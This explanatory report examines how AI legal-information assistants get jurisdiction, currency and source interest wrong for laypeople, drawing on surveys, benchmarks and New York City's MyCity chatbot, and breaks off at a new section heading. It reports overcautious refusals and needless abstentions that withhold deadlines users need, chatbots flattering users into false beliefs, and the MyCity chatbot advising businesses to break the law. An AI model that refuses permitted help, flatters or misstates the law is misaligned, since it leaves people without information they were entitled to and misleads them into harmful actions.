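# How AI legal-information assistants should handle jurisdiction and source interest when answering laypeople

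## People with legal problems and the assistants that answer them

An AI legal-information assistant is software that answers the public's questions about the law. It may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the AI summary above a search engine's results, or a tool that a legal aid organisation or a company has built only for legal help. Most of its users are laypeople, who have no legal training and are asking about a problem of their own, such as an eviction notice, a dismissal or a court deadline.

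Many people who take legal problems to an AI assistant would otherwise have nobody to ask. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulation of legal services in England and Wales, reports that around 32% of adults there with a legal problem get no professional support. Common reasons are cost and not knowing where to get help. The Board also commissioned a review of 234 documents from 70 organisations, and the reviewers found almost no standards specific to AI legal tools for consumers.

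A layperson needs a legal-information assistant to give an answer that is correct for the relevant jurisdiction and date. An assistant can write fluently and cite a real page but still give another jurisdiction's law, a rule that the legislature has since repealed, or the view of a law firm that wants the reader as a client.

### Who asks, and about what

The most direct evidence on how people use chatbots for legal problems comes from a UK survey by JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group on administrative justice. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports the results. The survey ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and recruited 3,287 people through Prolific, an online research panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used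 an AI chatbot for help with it. Among people with a recent problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, although the younger group did not have more legal problems. The share in the whole population is probably somewhat lower, because an online panel leaves out people who are not online.

American figures are higher. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, which found that nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question. But the survey seems to use a broader measure, counting any legal question whether or not it involved a dispute.

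Surveys of chatbot use also miss people who read an AI answer without looking for one. Google puts written summaries called AI Overviews on many of its results pages, and users cannot turn them off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. They got an Overview for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and for 34 of the 35 that began with "can". More than half of the searches concerned sport, and the rate for law and government was only 9.6%, so these figures don't show how often a tenant sees an Overview. The effect of phrasing may still matter, since a worried layperson probably types a whole question.

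The UK researchers asked their 233 chatbot users to share their conversations, and 77 did. Common topics included consumer disputes, housing problems (deposits, evictions, rent) and employment problems such as dismissal and discrimination. Others asked about family law, medical negligence, debt collection, insurance and court procedure. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes some of these conversations: one person's landlord was "claiming for all of my deposit", and another person asked "What are my rights?" about an electric car that had failed within months. The Law Gazette quotes someone who wanted to know how to address the magistrates.

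People often asked the chatbot for something other than legal information. They wanted it to draft complaints, to put their own solicitor's email into "normal person language", or to judge whether that solicitor had behaved reasonably. One told it to act as a senior family law solicitor and give tactical advice. That goes beyond general information towards the legal advice that US states reserve for licensed lawyers under their rules on unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Many also wanted reassurance. JUSTICE cites evidence from elsewhere that warm, friendly chatbots are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate replies.

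Only 6% of the 233, about fourteen people, relied on the chatbot alone. The average chatbot user drew on 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. Chatbot users were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) and somewhat more likely to have gone to a legal helpline or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. A second source may catch an error in the first, but the figures do not show the order in which people asked. In the Clio survey, 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer, and they may already have sent a letter or missed a deadline by the time they consult a second source.

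JUSTICE leaves it to future research to determine how often the replies were wrong and whether people acted on them. The participants also chose which conversations to share. In the United States, researchers at the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* give adults a fictional legal problem and watch them use an AI system on it. The lab also collects reports of bad answers, including answers with wrong information about rules or jurisdiction. These reports can show that an error happens, but not how often.

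### Why one legal question has many right answers

The answer to a legal question usually depends on the jurisdiction, meaning the country, state, province or city whose law governs the problem. By contrast, most factual questions, such as when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), have the same answer no matter who asks, where or when.

Researchers who test legal AI have had to account for differences in law between jurisdictions. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes housing questions that are repeated for each US state or territory, such as whether its eviction law explicitly regulates the landlords of mobile homes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) deals with fifty-state surveys, in which a researcher works out how every state treats one legal point. An automated system called STARA needed about 3.3 hours to complete such a survey for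 a single question.

The right answer also depends on the date. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* found numerous provisions that applied only before a certain date but remained in the statute books. Someone can therefore quote the official code exactly and still state a rule that no longer applies to anything new. Currency is the term for whether a rule was in force on the date that matters for the user's problem, which may be today or the day a tenancy ended.

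The law itself (a statute, regulation, court rule or judgment) is a primary source. A text about the law, such as a court's self-help page, a legal aid guide or a law firm's article, is a secondary source. Secondary sources are often more useful to a layperson because they explain in one place rules that are spread over several sections of a statute. But they have no legal force, so if a guide conflicts with the statute, the court will apply the statute.

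Primary sources differ in force too. Lawyers call a source's legal force its authority, which can be binding, persuasive or merely explanatory for a claim in a given place. Davies, a practising lawyer, describes a chatbot that offers a promising Tennessee ruling to a client facing a criminal charge in Kansas. The ruling is real law, but a Kansas court does not have to follow it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue more generally that a blog post, a dissenting opinion, an agency's FAQ and a controlling statute cannot support the same kind of claim. They use the term legal warrant to mean that the source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's place and date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it.

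Sources also differ by publisher. An official source is a page from a legislature, court or government body. It can be secondary, as the court's self-help page is. A firm page is one that a law firm publishes, and it may reproduce a statute word for word. It differs from an official source in its source interest, which is what the publisher stands to gain from the reader's belief or next step. For a law firm, that is usually a new client. Davies's column is a mild case, since it is a lawyer's argument for asking a lawyer. He may well be right, but it is still useful to know that the advice comes from a lawyer.

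Suppose now that a tenant types "my landlord has kept my deposit for 45 days". The message contains no place and no calendar date, and an answer can go wrong in three ways, which some invented numbers make plain:

- **Place.** The law where the home stands gives the landlord 60 days. The assistant states the 30-day limit of another state, and the tenant files a claim too early.
- **Date.** The legislature has cut the limit from 60 days to 30, and the new limit covers this tenancy. The assistant repeats the old one, so the tenant goes on waiting for money that is already overdue.
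- **Source interest.** The assistant takes its answer from a firm page and passes on the suggestion to hire a lawyer, though the tenant could have used a free complaints scheme. Every statement of law on the page may be correct.

In each case the tenant acts differently because of what the assistant wrote. A statement that can change what a person does, such as one about a deadline, a right or a remedy, is a consequential claim. The source matters most for these claims.

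### How an assistant produces an answer

There are several steps between the tenant's message and the reply, and the answer can lose part of its provenance at each one. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from: its publisher, document, passage, place and date.

**Training memory.** A language model can answer from the text it was trained on, without looking anything up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a closed-book exam. The model has no reliable record of which document a rule came from, so the rule's place, date and publisher can all be lost. When a question names no country, the model may also assume one, as *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found.

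Most assistants can also search the web, but they do not always do so. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, says that the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. The guide's examples of changing information include news and prices, and its examples of stable knowledge include mathematics and established facts, but neither list mentions law. A legal rule such as a deposit deadline can look like an established fact even though a legislature can change it.

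When an assistant searches the web, it seldom uses the user's exact words. ChatGPT typically rewrites them into one or more targeted queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and Google describes a similar "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches at once. A place name can be lost in the rewriting, or added, because ChatGPT may estimate the user's location from an internet address or draw on saved memories. OpenAI warns that a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another location) can affect the estimate. Anthropic lets developers supply a location but does not require one.

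Even a correct location may mislead. Location features mainly serve people who want something like a nearby restaurant and need results for where they are now. A tenant who wants a deposit back has normally moved out, perhaps to another state, and the law that applies is usually the law where they used to live.

In retrieval, the assistant fetches documents and writes its answer from them. This helps, but the commercial research tools for lawyers that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 still gave false or falsely sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those products are now old, but the explanation for their errors still applies. Most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the query, which may not be the law for the right place and period. For example, two states' deposit laws can use nearly the same words but set different deadlines.

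Each result from Anthropic's search tool includes an address, a title, the page's content and a "page age", which is the date the site was last updated. No field gives the type of publisher or the jurisdiction the page covers. A good model can often infer both from the address or the text, but it has to do so unprompted. The update date is a weak guide to whether the law on a page is current, because a firm can update its website without changing a paragraph about a repealed rule.

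Choosing reputable websites does not solve the jurisdiction problem. Xu and colleagues found that the domains cited in AI Overviews were on average more credible than those in the first-page search results, scoring 0.732 against 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the scores come from ratings of news sites, so a respected newspaper in the wrong country would score well. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear in the first-page results, so a user who scans that page may never see where the Overview came from.

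Many systems cut documents into short passages, called chunks, and give the model only those that seem relevant. A statute's title, definitions and effective date are often far from the subsection that states the number of days allowed. *StrucChunk* (2026) describes how cutting by length alone loses the context needed to interpret a sub-provision. A selected passage may also come from the wrong document. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a standard system on 362 documents with questions about non-disclosure agreements, and more than 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong document. Attaching a summary of its source document, about 150 characters long, to each passage sharply reduced these errors. They tested contracts and privacy policies, not statutes, but fifty states' laws on one subject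 are probably similar enough to cause the same problem.

The model then writes an answer from the question, the retrieved passages and its training memory. It can merge passages from different states into one rule. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model that saw far more text about a general rule in training may stick to it even when the retrieved passage contains the exception that applies. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had another language model check each one against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these were claims the pages did not address; for the rest, a page contradicted the Overview or the pages conflicted with one another. Unsupported claims were about as common with credible sources as with poor ones. Human reviewers agreed with the automated checker on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, so the measurement looks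 sound. However, the sample was full of sport and film, and the rate may not hold for law.

Finally, the assistant attaches links. Anthropic's tool quotes up to 150 characters of the source with each link, which is enough for a sentence that states a deadline but often not for the heading that names the state. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source, confirm that it supports the answer and check its date. That is good advice, but it leaves the checking to the person least equipped to do it. A tenant who follows the link and finds "30 days" on a real page will probably stop checking, even if the page is about another state.

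## When a source supports a statement of law

A link under an answer can lead to a real page that does not support what the answer tells the reader to do. Taranukhin and Shwartz proposed legal warrant as a test of whether a source gives that support, and they divide it into conditions that a person or a program can check one by one.

### The conditions for legal warrant

They write warrant as W(c, a, k), a relation between a claim in the answer (c), the source behind the claim or a note that there is none (a, for "authority"), and the legal context (k). The context includes the jurisdiction, the court or agency that would decide the matter, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. The relation holds if the source exists, supports the claim, applies in the user's context, is current for the date that matters, and has the legal status that the answer gives it.

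Whether a source supports a statement depends partly on the context, so the same sentence with the same citation can be warranted for one user and unwarranted for another. The condition about status concerns how the answer describes the source. A blog post meets this condition if the answer presents it as a blog post rather than as the law.

The test applies to consequential claims, so most statements in a long answer don't need this much checking. For a tool that serves the public, Taranukhin and Shwartz ask whether a reasonable layperson might act differently because of the statement. "You have 30 days to file" is consequential, while "deadlines vary, so check the local rules" usually is not. A definition of "notice to quit" is background if the user only wants to know what the words mean. It becomes consequential once the assistant uses it to tell a tenant that the landlord's letter is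 invalid.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which an answer can fail. Some of the examples below are theirs and others are invented.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | The answer cites a section of the housing code that does not exist. |
| Attribution | The answer cites the real deposit statute for a penalty that the statute does not contain. |
| Authority status | The answer presents a dissenting judge's opinion as the court's ruling. |
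| Jurisdiction | The answer treats a California trial court's order as controlling in a British Columbia housing dispute. |
| Temporality | The answer applies the "undue burden" test to abortion restrictions, although the US Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. |
| Procedural posture (the stage a case has reached) | The answer explains how to defend an eviction claim to a tenant who has already lost the case. |
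| False-premise compliance | A user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, and the answer supplies reasons. She was in the majority. |
| Epistemic overreach (more confidence than the evidence allows) | A user asks how long they have to file a claim over broken heating and names no place. The answer is "30 days". |

Misuse of real sources is common, though invented cases get most of the publicity because courts have punished lawyers for citing them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, including 933 in which someone cited a real source for something it does not support. The tracker includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often either kind occurs. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a professional research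 tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a real case, but the case does not contain the ruling attributed to it.

Laypeople are probably more exposed than lawyers to false-premise compliance, since they often start from a popular misconception or don't know the legal word for their problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a model accepting a mistaken premise and building on it as the most concerning outcome for people without lawyers, and probably the most likely. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and the test results below are mixed.

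### An appeal deadline

Suppose someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026. They ask an assistant whether they have 30 days to appeal. The assistant answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

That rule is real, current and, as the answer says, binding in federal courts, and it sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), doubles the limit to 60 days if the federal government or one of its agencies is on either side of the case. The Department is a federal agency, so the 30-day limit does not apply to this user. The cited rule supports the claim that ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days, but not the answer's claim that this user's appeal is due then.

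With a 30-day limit, this person's deadline would fall at the start of June, but the real deadline is 30 June. Someone who asked in mid-June would conclude that they were too late and might give up an appeal they could still file. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a person who had lost to a private company and believed they had 60 days could miss the deadline.

The user would probably not catch the error by following the link, and an automated check that compares each sentence with the cited passage could miss it too, because the passage does contain the 30-day rule.

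Taranukhin and Shwartz contrast this answer with a refusal, in which the assistant says it can't give legal advice and the user should see a lawyer. They count the refusal as a failure because, although it contains no false deadline, it omits the one fact the user needs, which is available and easy to state. Their preferred answer gives the ordinary 30-day rule, explains that a federal agency's involvement makes it 60 days, cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B) and tells the user to check who the parties are and how the rules count days. The original answer, with the same citation, would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

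### Why accuracy and relevance are not enough

An answer can state the law correctly but cite a source that doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer misgrounded, and give the example of one that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The citation matters to laypeople even when the answer is right, because they use citations in letters and at hearings, and a tenant who quotes the wrong section gives the landlord an easy reply. A wrong citation also suggests that the assistant did not get the rule from the source. It may have recalled the rule from its training instead, in which case nothing shows that the rule is still current.

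Engineers and lawyers also use "grounded" differently. In computer science, an answer is usually grounded if it follows the documents the system retrieved, whatever those documents are. But Magesh and colleagues count an answer as misgrounded if it faithfully repeats a document from the wrong jurisdiction. A vendor could therefore report that its tool's answers are grounded, in the engineers' sense, even when they give people another state's law.

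Some legal questions have no accurate yes-or-no answer because courts disagree or none has ruled. An answer can still be justified if it reports the disagreement.

Relevance is an even weaker test of whether a source supports a statement of law. One research tool in the Magesh study was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that also contains the word "moral".

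Demir tested what models do when every available source is on topic but none is right. Each test item is a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed, and the model has to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly small, cheap models using little reasoning and could not look anything up, so a leading model with a search tool would probably do better. But free assistants often run on small models, and a search can easily miss the right statute.

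Caution also has drawbacks. The most careful system in the study was a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items without a correct one, but it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was on the list. Every generative model wrongly rejected the correct holding in fewer than 8% of those items. Demir reasons that a needless abstention means one extra lookup for a lawyer. It may do more harm to a layperson, who may have nowhere else to look.

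### Official publication and the MyCity chatbot

An official source seems the safest choice for an assistant, and a government's own chatbot seems safer still. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of its MyCity digital services project. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*.

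In March 2024 The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot said that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The tips and cash answers were false, and landlords may refuse vouchers only in rare circumstances. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord won't make repairs, and it answered with a flat no. Reporters then asked the same question twice in the same words and got two very different answers.

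Quartz found that the city's website correctly described housing discrimination over a lawful source of income, including rental assistance, as illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The city chatbot's error on this point therefore did not necessarily come from the city's pages. An assistant's paraphrase of an official page is not an official source, no matter who runs the assistant.

After the first report, the city added a warning that people should not use the responses as legal or professional advice. When the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. The city also improved some of the chatbot's answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and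 put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to NYC.gov.

The reporters and their readers chose the questions, so nobody knows what share of all the chatbot's answers was wrong. The chatbot also ran on 2023 technology, and a current model reading the same pages would probably make fewer mistakes. But most of those pages would still be secondary sources, even though a government publishes them.

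### What retrieval of real documents achieved

The best-known test of whether retrieval solves these problems is the Stanford audit by Magesh and colleagues, which is now more than two years old. They assembled 202 questions, 40 copied word for word from existing test material, and registered the set publicly before the test so that they could not later select the questions that produced bad answers. The set included 80 general research questions (such as bar exam problems), 70 that depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 22 that contained a false premise, and 30 that asked for simple facts about cases. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted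 as incomplete.

| Tool | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes and commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and regulations | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by in-house lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial* (2024), gives slightly higher figures of more than 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and more than 34% for Westlaw. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

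The kinds of error are more useful today than the error rates. Lexis+ AI described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the undue burden test still applied to abortion restrictions. It cited three articles that discuss the end of that test, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Both answers had working links to on-topic sources, but those sources contradicted the claims.

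Magesh and colleagues also looked for the likely causes of the hallucinations, although they could not see inside the products. Sources that did not legally apply contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from Westlaw. These sources came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerned the wrong statute or were no longer good law. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause of Westlaw's hallucinations, at 61%, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant and helpful, so better retrieval alone would not have corrected those answers.

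Newer models still make such errors. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems, built from two retrieval methods and four language models, on the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and a national civil code in French. The newest model was GPT-5, which has since been superseded. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%.

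The retrieval method made a large difference with the same model. GPT-5 gave an unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on the GDPR when it used a keyword search, and in 36% when it used a search that matches meaning. These errors were mostly isolated. With the keyword search, the answers contained about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of the claims lacked support. An answer with 17 sound statements and a false deadline is still dangerous, so whether that rate is acceptable depends on which claims are wrong.

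Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer errors than those written from a citizen's or an official's. False premises caused high error rates in a separate set of questions drafted by legal experts. The Stanford audit, however, found the highest accuracy on false-premise questions, so the evidence on this failure is unsettled. The new study offers little evidence on place and date, since only three of the 317 questions in its main set depended on them.

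### Restricting the assistant to trusted sources

One remedy is to let an assistant retrieve only from documents that experts trust. Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024), in *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, tried this on 323 real questions that laypeople had posted to a legal advice forum on Reddit. Law professors and law students wrote reference answers, each with a citation. The trusted collection consisted of 850 documents that the experts had cited for other questions. For each new question, the system fetched the one document with the most similar text and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then judged whether GPT-3.5's answer contradicted the expert's.

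GPT-3.5 contradicted the expert in 11.8% of cases without retrieval, 8.7% with the trusted collection and 8.3% with a search of the whole web. The two kinds of retrieval differed by about one answer, so they performed about equally well. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, contradicted the expert in 4.4% of cases without retrieval, so at least in 2024, changing the model helped more than changing the sources.

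These figures measure only accuracy, because the grader compared the answers with each other and did not check whether the sources supported them. In one example, a 16-year-old's car door hit another car and the teenager drove off. The system with the trusted collection correctly warned that this could be a hit-and-run. But the printed extract from the document it retrieved is about who pays for damage to a car and does not mention leaving the scene, so the warning probably came from the model's training.

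The experts also answered under Canadian law, the law they knew, although the forum is not limited to Canadians. An answer could therefore earn full marks and still be wrong for the person who asked. The paper's sample citation, on who keeps the dog after a divorce, is a law firm's page, so a "trusted" source here need not be official or disinterested.

The better argument for a small collection is that people can maintain it. A legal aid organisation can read 850 documents, label each with its jurisdiction and date, and remove those that new legislation has made outdated, which nobody can do for the whole web. But a small collection covers less. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on articles by its publisher's own lawyers, and it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford questions. Those were lawyers' questions, though, and a collection built around evictions and deposits might cover most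 of what laypeople ask.

### When to cite a guide and when to cite the statute

Legal warrant requires a source that supports the claim and an honest description of what that source is. The source need not be primary for every claim, so assistants don't always have to cite statutes, which most laypeople can't easily use. A tenant who wants a deposit back needs to know what to write, whom to send it to and what happens next. A court's self-help page can warrant the claim that the court advises tenants to write to the landlord first, but it is weaker support for the claim that the law requires them to.

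A secondary source is the better citation when the user needs practical steps that no statute sets out, such as which form to use or what to bring to a hearing. It is also better when the rule is spread over several provisions. In the Veterans Affairs example, a court guide that set the 30-day and 60-day limits side by side would have served the user better than a link to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) alone. When a rule comes from judgments, a good guide is again the better citation, because the lawyer who wrote it has already read them. The tools in the Stanford audit sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one party's argument as the ruling.

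The primary source is the better citation for a specific number of days, sum of money or penalty, because a guide may be older than the last amendment. It is also better when the user will need to show the source to someone else, since a landlord can dismiss a charity's leaflet more easily than a section of the housing code.

Many answers need both a primary source and a guide. An assistant can use the guide to explain the problem, check each consequential claim, such as a deadline, against the primary source, and cite both, saying which is the law and which explains it. If it can't find the primary source, it should tell the user that the claim comes from a guide, and give the guide's date and the place it covers. A law firm's article can serve as the guide, though the firm has an interest in what the reader does next.

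## Which place's law applies, and when to ask

Before an assistant can look up a deadline, it has to work out which place's law sets it. It can go wrong in three ways. It may silently assume a place the user never mentioned. It may know the place but misstate the law there. Or it may know roughly where the user is but choose the wrong body of law, such as a national rule on a matter that a state governs, or the law of the user's new home in a dispute about the old one.

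These errors need different remedies. Asking "Which state is the flat in?" keeps the assistant from silently assuming a state, but it won't help if the assistant then recalls that state's law wrongly. A vaguer question, such as "Where are you?", may get a true answer that leads to the wrong statute.

### Assuming a country without saying so

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, by Wang and Suresh, measures which country's rules models use when a prompt doesn't indicate a country. The researchers wrote 60 short prompts on matters such as tax, dismissal, benefits and health care (for example, "Unemployment insurance and its coverage") and removed every clue to a country. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese under three conditions that differed in the system prompt, the developer's standing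 instruction to the model. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by hand with the country whose rules they mainly used.

In the study's best-known figures, 74.5% of English answers used a US framework and 53.3% of Chinese answers used a Chinese one. Both figures come only from the condition in which the system prompt told the model to give a single best answer. With no system prompt, or one asking the model to be helpful, direct and concise, English answers in particular settled on one country much less often. The table pools all seven models by combining the paper's separate rates for American and Chinese models.

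| System prompt | Language | US framework | Chinese framework | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

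Most of the remaining answers used some other country's law, including 16% of the English ones under the single-answer instruction. With no system prompt, about 72% of the English answers and 48% of the Chinese ones compared several countries or stayed general. The study doesn't report how often answers asked the user which country they meant, because the annotator had no separate label for clarifying questions.

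The language of the prompt affected which country's law the models used more than the developer's location did. American models used a US framework in fewer than 1% of their answers to prompts in Chinese. A tenant in Los Angeles who writes in Chinese may therefore get an answer based on Chinese law, even from an American product.

The prompts were more like headings than questions, so these rates don't predict what happens when a tenant writes three paragraphs about a landlord. Such a message usually contains a clue to the country, and the user can correct a wrong guess. The effect of the single-answer instruction is probably more useful to developers, because telling an assistant to be brief and decisive may lead it to replace a cautious general answer with a confident one about the wrong country.

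Early chatbots also often assumed a jurisdiction without saying so. Ryan and Hardie, in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, describe a test at the Open University in the UK. They put the same six questions on family, employment, consumer and housing law to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. The first answers were often based on American law, often without making this clear. For most questions, the researchers had to add "is there any English law that covers this problem?" to get an answer based on English law.

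The chatbots' replies to the follow-up question show that they could answer under English law, but they did not do so until someone asked. A layperson would have had no reason to ask, because nothing in the first answer looked foreign. We can infer little about today's assistants, however, from six questions put to products that have since changed completely.

### Knowing the place but not its law

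An assistant can misstate a place's law even when the question names the place. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They removed anything that pointed to a country, then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer the question, cite a law down to the section and summarise that section. Each model answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept its most common answer. Two lawyers compared these 900 outputs with the legislation.

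| Place | Any error | Major error | Major error, housing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 29% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 41% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 61% |

These are error rates for summaries of the cited sections, not rates of bad advice, and the lawyers counted a citation that was off by one subsection as a minor error. The gap between cities is still large, and it is larger for major errors than for errors overall. Only 0.5% of the outputs cited a law that did not exist.

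The models did worst on the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state law. They cited it 32 times, and every summary was wrong to some degree. They did much better on the Fair Work Act, which governs employment across Australia, with errors in 39% of the 33 outputs that cited it.

Curran and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text explains the pattern. Language models make more mistakes about things that appear rarely in their training data. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so California's laws probably appear on many more law firm sites, blogs and official pages. The same reasoning would explain why answers about a national Australian act were better than answers about a state one. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so this is a conjecture.

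The way each place organises its law is another possible explanation. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, which may have made it easier for the models. They cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, against 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. But this can't explain why the models did worse on Sydney than on London, where the law is spread more widely.

The results of *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) fit the training-data conjecture. Three models cited the correct article of the EU's GDPR for 94% to 100% of direct questions, but the correct article of Saudi Arabia's data protection law for only 6.5% to 40%. When they failed to cite the correct Saudi article, they mostly gave a specific wrong number with confidence.

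Newer models still make errors of this kind when they answer from memory. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each of the 153 questions named one of the 50 states or the District of Columbia, and each model answered every question twice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times on 25 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit. Both models ran with little or no reasoning and no search tool, so an ordinary chat product should do better.

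Errors of place are hard to count because an answer that looks like another state's law may be an outdated law from the right state. Counting every wrong answer that matched another state's limit would have given totals of 47 and 37, but many of those answers also matched an older limit from the state in the question, or the same limit under another reporting convention. For example, Claude's figure of 41% for parents in Oklahoma is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018.

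Repeating a question gives some warning of an error. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the less likely that answer was to be wrong. But the model made every substitution error in Feng's main count twice in identical form, so agreement between attempts doesn't prove that the answer is right.

Giving the model the local law works better. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system from a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a collection of legal sources limited to New South Wales tenancies. It reached the correct outcome on 82.3% of 300 test questions. That figure is not comparable with the Sydney results above, because Curran and colleagues graded summaries of sections, while Liang and colleagues graded outcomes. But it suggests that even a small model can handle law that was rare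 in its training data if it is given the text.

In 20.7% of the answers, the system reached the correct outcome but made a serious error, such as giving an unsupported deadline, using material from the wrong kind of tenancy, or failing to ask about a missing decisive fact. When the researchers made the system check each source for jurisdiction, type of tenancy and topic before using it, these failures fell to 15.7%, although accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Further checks on the evidence and on whether to answer at all reduced them to 5.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

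### The wrong level of government or the wrong fact

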